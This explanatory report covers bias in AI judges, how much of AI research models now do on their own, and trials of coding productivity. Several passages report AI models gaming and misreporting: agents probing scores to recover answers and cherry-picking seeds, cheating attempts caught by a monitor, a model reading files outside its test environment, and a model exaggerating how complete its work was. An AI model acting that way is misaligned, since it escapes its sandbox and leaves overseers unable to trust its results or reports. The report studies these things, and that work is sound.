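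Some models still favor their own answers after researchers control for quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly at all in two weaker Claude models, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Claude and GPT judges also gave higher scores to other models in their own family. The self-bias was small, comparable to a score difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but it could determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

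*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgements, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. The bias appeared even when the names of the models were hidden, so the cause may be a preference for a familiar style. Some earlier studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) link the bias to how predictable a text is to the judge.

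Anthropic tests its own models for a related bias and found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first Anthropic model to do so since Opus 4.7. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists studies in which model judges were also swayed by an answer's position, length or emotional tone.

Blind spots are harder to find than favouritism. A judge that can't detect a certain security flaw will miss it in anyone's code, so comparing its scores for different authors won't reveal the blind spot. Finding it takes a person or another test that can detect the flaw.

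### Checking the judges

One remedy is to compare the judge's scores with people's. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical ranking), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The team found no systematic error in the few cases where Opus's scores differed greatly from the human ones. The agreement is good, but the sample was small, and the team had refined its instructions using these two models' mistakes.

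A judge can also be consistent but wrong. When the team had judges score the same transcripts five times, the Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied much more. Repeating the scoring would reveal some of GPT-5's errors, but not an error that Claude makes every time.

Tests with known answers don't need human labels. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, hid the instructions from the auditor and judge, and compared the results with those for unaltered models. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the unaltered ones for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model already showed about as often. Instructed traits may, however, be easier to find than traits that arise by accident in training. Anthropic also tested the Claude judge that compared Claude's next steps with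 researchers', using cases where the human choice was known to be strong.

Developers can also use other companies' models as judges. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran Claude and GPT auditors on 181 scenarios, which gave 362 transcripts for each tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored every transcript. If one judge overrates models from its own family by 0.3 points and the other two are fair, averaging the three scores reduces the error to 0.1 points.

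Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got the best results from this panel, so Claude's good showing didn't depend on Claude judges alone. But Opus 4.5 was one of the three judges, and GPT-5.1, a model closely related to GPT-5.2, was another. Competitors such as Grok 4 had neither advantage. An outside judge may not be fully independent either. *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour not only their own answers but also models that function similarly to themselves. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the tool independent of any AI company. That helps with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't remove blind spots that the models share.

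Human review has caught serious problems that automated checks missed. While Mythos 5.1 was in training, Anthropic staff found that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details. A full audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or left obvious openings for it. Anthropic had checked many of them with older models that weren't capable enough to find the ways to cheat.

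Outside evaluators have also found problems that Anthropic's own tests didn't. In one of thousands of trials, a partner saw Fable 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. The audit may have missed this kind of behaviour because it is so rare. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, there is about a 66 percent chance (0.9999 to the power 4,100) that it never appears in 4,100 sessions, in which case even a perfect judge could not detect it.

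## How much of the research do models carry out themselves?

Models can do long stretches of AI research without help when people have set the goal and a program can score each attempt. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents designed every experiment and got much better results than two researchers. The evidence is weaker for work without a clear score, and people still choose the problems.

### Speeding up training code

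Anthropic has given a series of its models the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asked each to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times the result and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude Mythos 5 later made it nearly 70 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

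Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speed-ups, because they depend on how much the original code can be improved. A model that cuts a program's running time from 52 minutes to one gets a 52-fold speed-up, but the same finished program would count as only a twofold speed-up if an engineer had already cut the time to two minutes. The test is better for comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same code. But Anthropic gives no estimate of how long a person would need to reach a 52-fold speed-up, so it is unclear how much skilled work the newer models save.

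By September 2026, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tests, and the company did not run those tests for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Gains are much smaller on code that experts have already tuned. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that improves programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version, then puts the more promising ones into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one of the matrix calculations in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent.

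These two numbers imply that the calculation took up only about 5 percent of the training time. Running it 1.23 times as fast cuts its time by 19 percent, and 19 percent of 5 percent is about 1 percent. Even if AlphaEvolve had eliminated the time for this calculation, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

One percent of a frontier training run is still worth a lot of money. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve has cut the work of tuning such calculations from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A scheduling rule the tool discovered recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, adds that Google now uses the tool regularly in designing its AI chips. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken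 people months.

It is hard to measure how much research AI does from successes like these. METR (2026) notes that they are difficult to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the attempts that worked. AlphaEvolve can also need a lot of human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using it to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But the researchers had to design the environment, run a small trial, work out why results on held-out data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, and fix bottlenecks in the larger run.

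### People and agents in the same contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Both people and AI agents have entered, and every record comes with its code. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

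Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each alongside a person. Teams had built all four agents specifically for machine-learning research and optimisation. One discovered that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate. However, recent human records look much the same, and four is too few to tell whether agents have shallower ideas than people. The public history also leaves out failed attempts, how much compute the agents used and how closely people guided them. The agents may also have picked up some of the ideas from public code in their training data.

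Most of the speed-up came from shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library, which made training about 21 times faster. Because speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 (31 ÷ 21). One of those ideas was Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which Moonshot later used for Kimi K2. The contest can therefore produce methods that work at much larger scale, although many of its tricks probably don't.

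The Decoder reports later figures from METR that suggest how much human effort the contest has taken. By then there were 82 improvements and a 33-fold speed-up. METR estimated that each 1 percent of speed-up had taken people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speed-up is about 350 compounded steps of 1 percent, so the total would be around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR stresses that its 16-hour estimate is very uncertain.

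A related contest ranks entries by training steps instead of minutes. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by Prime Intellect, an AI company with idle computing power, describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code ran about 10,000 experiments. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the best human entry at the time.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which Prime Intellect tested 18 models. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600 steps. The agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, took almost nine days and reached 2,726 steps, 82 percent of the way from the baseline to the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second, at 54 percent. For most models, these are the best results from several attempts, so a typical run would do worse.

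None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models came up with similar ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. They repeated tests that gave borderline results, removed techniques that no longer helped, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one noisy result, or rejected it because their own code had crashed.

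### Running a whole project

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked in parallel, shared findings and code, and chose their own experiments.

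The score for each method was the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(accuracy with the method − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70 percent recovers half of the gap.

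Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. In five more days, the agents recovered 97 percent. This took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and model access.

The agents had some advantages over the researchers. They worked about seven times as many hours, assuming the researchers worked eight-hour days and so put in about 112 hours in total. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. On coding tasks, they ignored the teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked.

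Results on new data are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, the latter about double the human result. The second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent. The team apparently hasn't run the same test on the method that recovered 97 percent.

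People chose the problem, built the datasets and scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Those directions made a large difference. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered under 69 percent, a little less than three times the human figure. But agents given more detailed instructions, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that could plan their own work.

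In August 2026, Anthropic extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a small model and tested it. Depending on the problem, they closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

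On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the distance on average, while six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their proposals, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. At least one human proposal was also well above the human average. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one, which would put the latter at roughly 70 percent if both figures come from the same tests.

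This project also got much further with a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. It closed 65 percent of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the agents mostly refined known ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used the same published technique. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

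### Choosing the next step

Most research has no running score to show whether it is going well. To test its models' judgement in such work, Anthropic used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour. Each model was given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

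Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Either figure could be off by about eight points by chance, but the rise is probably real because both models were tested on the same moments.

Winning here is easier than it sounds, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, partly to check that the judge didn't favour other Claude models. The models won at only about 20 percent of those moments.

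Combining the two results gives an estimate of when a model would beat researchers overall. Suppose that researchers are about to go wrong in a share *p* of decisions and about to make a strong move in the rest. The model's overall win rate is then 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*), which exceeds one half only when *p* is above about 68 percent. If researchers went wrong a quarter of the time, the model would win 31 percent of the comparisons.

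That threshold is approximate, because the sampling error in the 64 percent figure alone would allow anything from about 58 to 83 percent, and many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves. A model can also be useful well below the threshold, because a researcher can ask for its suggestion and reject it. But researchers don't know at the time whether they are about to go astray.

Mythos 5.1 showed a similar weakness in judgement. In Anthropic's internal CoBench test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. In everyday use, the model often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was.

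METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it particularly impressive on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, although METR suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model did worse than experts at open-ended research and at reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

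### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI called GPT‑5.3‑Codex "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI, the model helped with debugging and deployment, tracked patterns during its training, and built tools that helped researchers compare its behaviour with that of earlier models. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work it was getting done per turn, Codex devised simple text-matching rules for spotting progress and requests for clarification, applied them to the session logs and wrote a report. This work contributed to building the model, but people decided what they wanted to find out. OpenAI did not estimate how much of the total work the model had done, so "instrumental" is hard to check.

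OpenAI made a more specific claim in September 2026, when its *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the deadline for building one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

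The published data only partly support the claim. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, according to an automated classifier. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, and human interns need help too. More importantly, OpenAI doesn't discuss success rates for tasks lasting a few days, which are the hardest part of the definition to meet.

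OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday. One agent per researcher, running day and night, would nearly reach that. eWeek notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

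Changes in how researchers get help are better evidence that the agents do useful work. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly.

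Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT‑5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*

### Who sets the direction?

OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens its coding agents produced, which is consistent with that account but weak evidence for it, because decisions take few tokens whoever makes them. This division of work would change if OpenAI met its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune reports that such a system could set its own research questions.

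Researchers disagree about whether research taste, the ability to pick good problems and promising ideas, will keep limiting what models can do. Anthropic argues that taste may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The NanoGPT records give this some support, since shallow and moderate changes produced most of the speed-up. Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually acquire taste, as they have other skills they once lacked, and cites the rise from 51 to 64 percent in the next-step test as an early sign.

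Wen and colleagues question whether models need taste if they can try enough different ideas. Their agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. On this view, the scarce human skill would be designing tests that agents can't game, and people would spend less time proposing ideas.

This works best when experiments take little time and compute. In the weak-to-strong project, each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas that failed. A frontier developer can't test hundreds of ideas at full scale, and small experiments don't always predict what will work on a large model, as the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed. METR suspects that much AI research provides sparser and more expensive feedback than the usual tests do, and so depends more on foresight. A good idea can also be worth more than its immediate gain, as Muon was.

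Anthropic accepts that more data and compute alone might never produce the judgement of a great researcher. Models' improvement on the next-step test is some evidence against a fixed limit, but the test covers single decisions within projects that people had already chosen. Neither Anthropic's agent projects nor the speedruns let a model decide what was worth studying.

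## Are developers faster with AI when it is tested?

The best-known randomized trial of AI coding tools found that experienced programmers were slower with them in early 2025. Most later studies find that developers produce more code with AI, with increases ranging from about 20 percent to more than 100 percent, but the gains in finished software are much smaller. No published trial seems to have measured how much 2026 AI agents speed up the people who build frontier models.

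### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

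Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use any generative AI, including code completion. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes after another programmer reviewed their work. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took two hours on average.

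The developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so time is a better measure here than lines of code or pull requests. AI can increase those counts by making code wordier or splitting the same work into more pieces.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how far chance could plausibly have moved the result, runs from 2 to 39 percent longer. The raw averages differ by 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this with the following formula:

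log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not. The forecast stands in for the task's difficulty, and AI could not affect the forecast because the developer made it before the coin flip. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19 percent increase means that β is about 0.17. Because the formula uses logarithms, a task that goes from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as one that goes from one hour to two.

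Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they still estimated that it had saved them 20 percent, although it had slowed them down. The 34 economists METR asked predicted a 39 percent cut, and the 54 machine-learning experts, some from frontier AI companies, predicted 38 percent. The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

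The trial is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown. Its confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and one of METR's alternative methods gives a somewhat wider range. But even the most favourable end of the interval is far from the 24 percent cut in completion time that developers had forecast.

### Why were they slower?

METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to stop using it when it slowed them down, but they probably used it too often because they believed it was helping.

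AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour working on a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. Three-quarters of the developers read every line the AI wrote, and 56 percent often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking up information, and spent time writing prompts, reviewing and cleaning up the results (9 percent of their time) and waiting for output (4 percent). They were also idle somewhat more often.

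The other three explanations concern the code. The projects were large and complex, the developers already knew them well, and some of what they knew was not written down. A model might, for example, remove an odd-looking line that older software depends on, because that dependency isn't documented. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of tasks they knew best, and they found it most useful for unfamiliar ones, such as writing a type of test they had never written before. METR warns that these subgroups are too small for firm conclusions.

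### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, but each worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between them don't bias the comparison. METR also got similar results when it accounted for similarities between tasks done by the same developer.

The small number matters more for predicting results elsewhere. *Modelling Variation in the METR Uplift Study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeat trials might find if the effect of AI varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The results could then range from developers taking 55 percent less time with AI to taking 193 percent more, with a 66 to 79 percent probability of a slowdown. The width of that range depends heavily on the borrowed assumption about variation. METR does not claim that its developers are typical of programmers in general.

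Another objection is that the developers had little practice with the tool. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, although 93 percent had used language models. METR gave them all basic training. It found that developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference.

The study had too few experienced Cursor users to show whether long practice helps. The paper reported only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25 percent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. This developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup for the two to roughly zero.

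METR largely accepts the objection about familiar code. It counts familiarity among the likely causes of the slowdown and thinks its results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in code the programmer doesn't know.

METR's checks on how the trial was run are reassuring. Developers used AI against the rules in 3 of the 54 recordings METR examined, and did not use it in about 16 percent of the recordings where it was allowed. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent when measured by the length of the recordings and 24 percent when measured by the developers' own time reports. The tools were also among the best available at the time, but they did not remain so for long. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had just appeared.

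### The follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

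The table converts each change in time into a speed factor, which is the old time divided by the new time. For example, an 18 percent cut in time gives 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.22.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed factor | Interval as speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
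| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Neither group in the second trial was clearly faster with AI, since both intervals include zero effect. The evidence for a change between the trials is stronger. If the first two rows are independent estimates, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because six of the original developers are missing from the second row.

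METR considers the new figures a poor guide to the real effect, and probably a lower bound on the speed-up, mainly because the trial lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

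For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three. If the developer submits all ten to the trial, the total falls from 20 hours to 16.3, a speed factor of 1.23. If the developer holds back the three tasks that benefit most, the measured speed factor is only 1.05.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably shifted the result in the same direction. Developers who expect to lose more time by working without AI are likely to want more money for doing it. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and that the pay cut contributed.

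Some developers also did not finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it is.

Errors in recording time could also bias the result in either direction. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. If two agents work side by side for an hour and the developer logs an hour for each task, the log shows two hours instead of one, which makes AI look slower. A developer who logs only the minutes spent typing prompts, and not the time lost switching between tasks, makes AI look faster.

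Developers also reported differences in code quality and in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so the times aren't always for equal work. Some chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, and for them the time saved may exceed the gain in value. Becker and colleagues noted in the 2025 paper that developers who rely on AI may become slower without it, which would increase the measured speed-up even if they worked no faster with AI than before.

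An outside reanalysis gives some idea of how large the missing gains might be. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample, with 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25 percent. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these were near the top of the observed range, the estimated overall speed-up rose to 20 percent.

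TFD intended these assumptions to give a high estimate, and METR's survey shows only that up to half of the developers held back some tasks, not that half of all tasks were missing. But AI may also have sped up the missing tasks more than any that remained, as in the example of 2 hours with AI against 20 without. The data can't rule out a much larger speed-up for heavy users of agents.

METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error for the whole group. But the people who refused to work without AI may be the most relevant for frontier developers.

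### Other randomized trials

Earlier trials, mostly of code completion, had found clear gains. In a 2023 experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers built a basic web server 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work, and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Three later field experiments covered 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), they completed 26 percent more tasks with AI, and less experienced developers gained more. These experiments counted completed tasks instead of timing tasks fixed in advance.

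*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews field experiments that gave AI tools to randomly chosen developers. Some found a significant increase in merged pull requests, and others found no significant change.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that avoids the main problems of the second trial. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back, and nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

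This task is much closer to frontier AI work than fixing bugs in an open-source library. The result suggests that a newer model can make a large difference to the same kind of work, so trials of older tools are a poor guide to current ones. But it only compares two models with each other, so the full uplift from Fable 5 over unaided work remains unknown. Speeding up a script also suits agents particularly well, because they can measure every attempt.

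### More code, held up in review

Company records cover far more people than these trials, but without random assignment, researchers have to separate the effect of AI from other differences between users and non-users. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms and about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that all the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI. They defend the assumption by noting that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that probably have little to do with a firm's growth.

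| Output | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant, at most +12% |

The last row counts firms' finished work, including tasks whose code was in use. The gains from agents mostly disappear in this row. An increase of up to 12 percent is still possible, well below the 30 percent increase in code. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to the extra work of reviewing code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

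The number of finished tasks could miss a gain if tasks had become bigger. Chen and Stratton tested this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. Firms might also have used the gains to employ fewer engineers instead of producing more software. The study found no significant fall in engineering employment, but it could rule out only falls of more than 13.8 percent, so some gain in output per engineer may be missing from the table. The effects are averages over whole firms, including people who hardly used the tools, and regular users probably gained more.

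*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern with larger numbers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent, but produced only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases than developers without AI. App stores received more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

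Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how poorly AI and human effort substitute for each other in making software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A standard formula for combining two inputs shows what this implies. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

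where *A* is the work that AI speeds up and *H* is the work that still depends on people, both starting at 1. If *A* rises by 180 percent to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of *A* would raise output by no more than 26 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why faster coding can add so little once other work is holding up production.

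Individual companies can do better than these averages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, with no limit on their use of the tools. The company came close to the target in April 2026, by which time about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

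He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, using developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends. Simply comparing users with non-users would have greatly overstated AI's effect, because early adopters at this company had already produced far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. With strict controls for other month-to-month changes at the company, output reached about 1.5 times its earlier level, and it would take roughly nine months of use to reach 2 times.

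This slow rise partly supports the objection that METR's first developers had too little practice. However, the tools also improved during those months, and the study could not separate the effects of different models. The gains came mostly in newer projects and were very small in old ones, which fits METR's explanation that large, mature projects limit what AI can do.

Code review was also strained at this company. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated reviewers soon covered more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not undo or repair a larger share of changes, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered. But these counts would not include problems that nobody has noticed, and merged pull requests are not yet finished products.

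Microsoft's results are closer to the average in Chen and Stratton's data. Murphy-Hill and colleagues at the company studied tens of thousands of its engineers in early 2026. They estimate that those who took up Claude Code or Microsoft's own command-line agent merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months of the study. These engineers already had Copilot for code completion, chat and agent work inside their editors, so the 24 percent is in addition to whatever those tools had added.

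A different study of Microsoft engineers, which He and colleagues cite, found about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. That figure is harder to interpret, because an engineer with a lot of code to write that week will probably use more AI and merge more pull requests, even if AI doesn't increase their output.

### What carries over to frontier developers

At least one frontier developer, Google, has run a randomized trial on its own engineers. In 2024, Elise Paradis and colleagues found that the engineers completed a set coding task about 21 percent faster with AI. The trial came before today's coding agents and did not measure their effect on AI research. Companies may have run other trials without publishing them.

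The 19 percent slowdown METR measured in early 2025 is a poor estimate for a company like Anthropic in late 2026. Its engineers have much better models, and many have long practice managing several agents at once. Much of their code is also newer than the ten-year-old projects in METR's trial. These differences suggest a larger benefit from AI. But engineers at frontier AI companies know their own systems very well, and METR found that AI helped least where developers had such knowledge.

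Most of the trials and company studies cover ordinary software development, but AI researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results. The gains in pull requests at Microsoft and other software companies are therefore weak evidence about the speed of AI research.

The review bottleneck probably carries over, since Anthropic reports that human review has become a constraint. Its automated reviewer may partly ease this constraint, as automated review did at the company that He and colleagues studied. However, Anthropic has not published how much time its staff now spend checking code.

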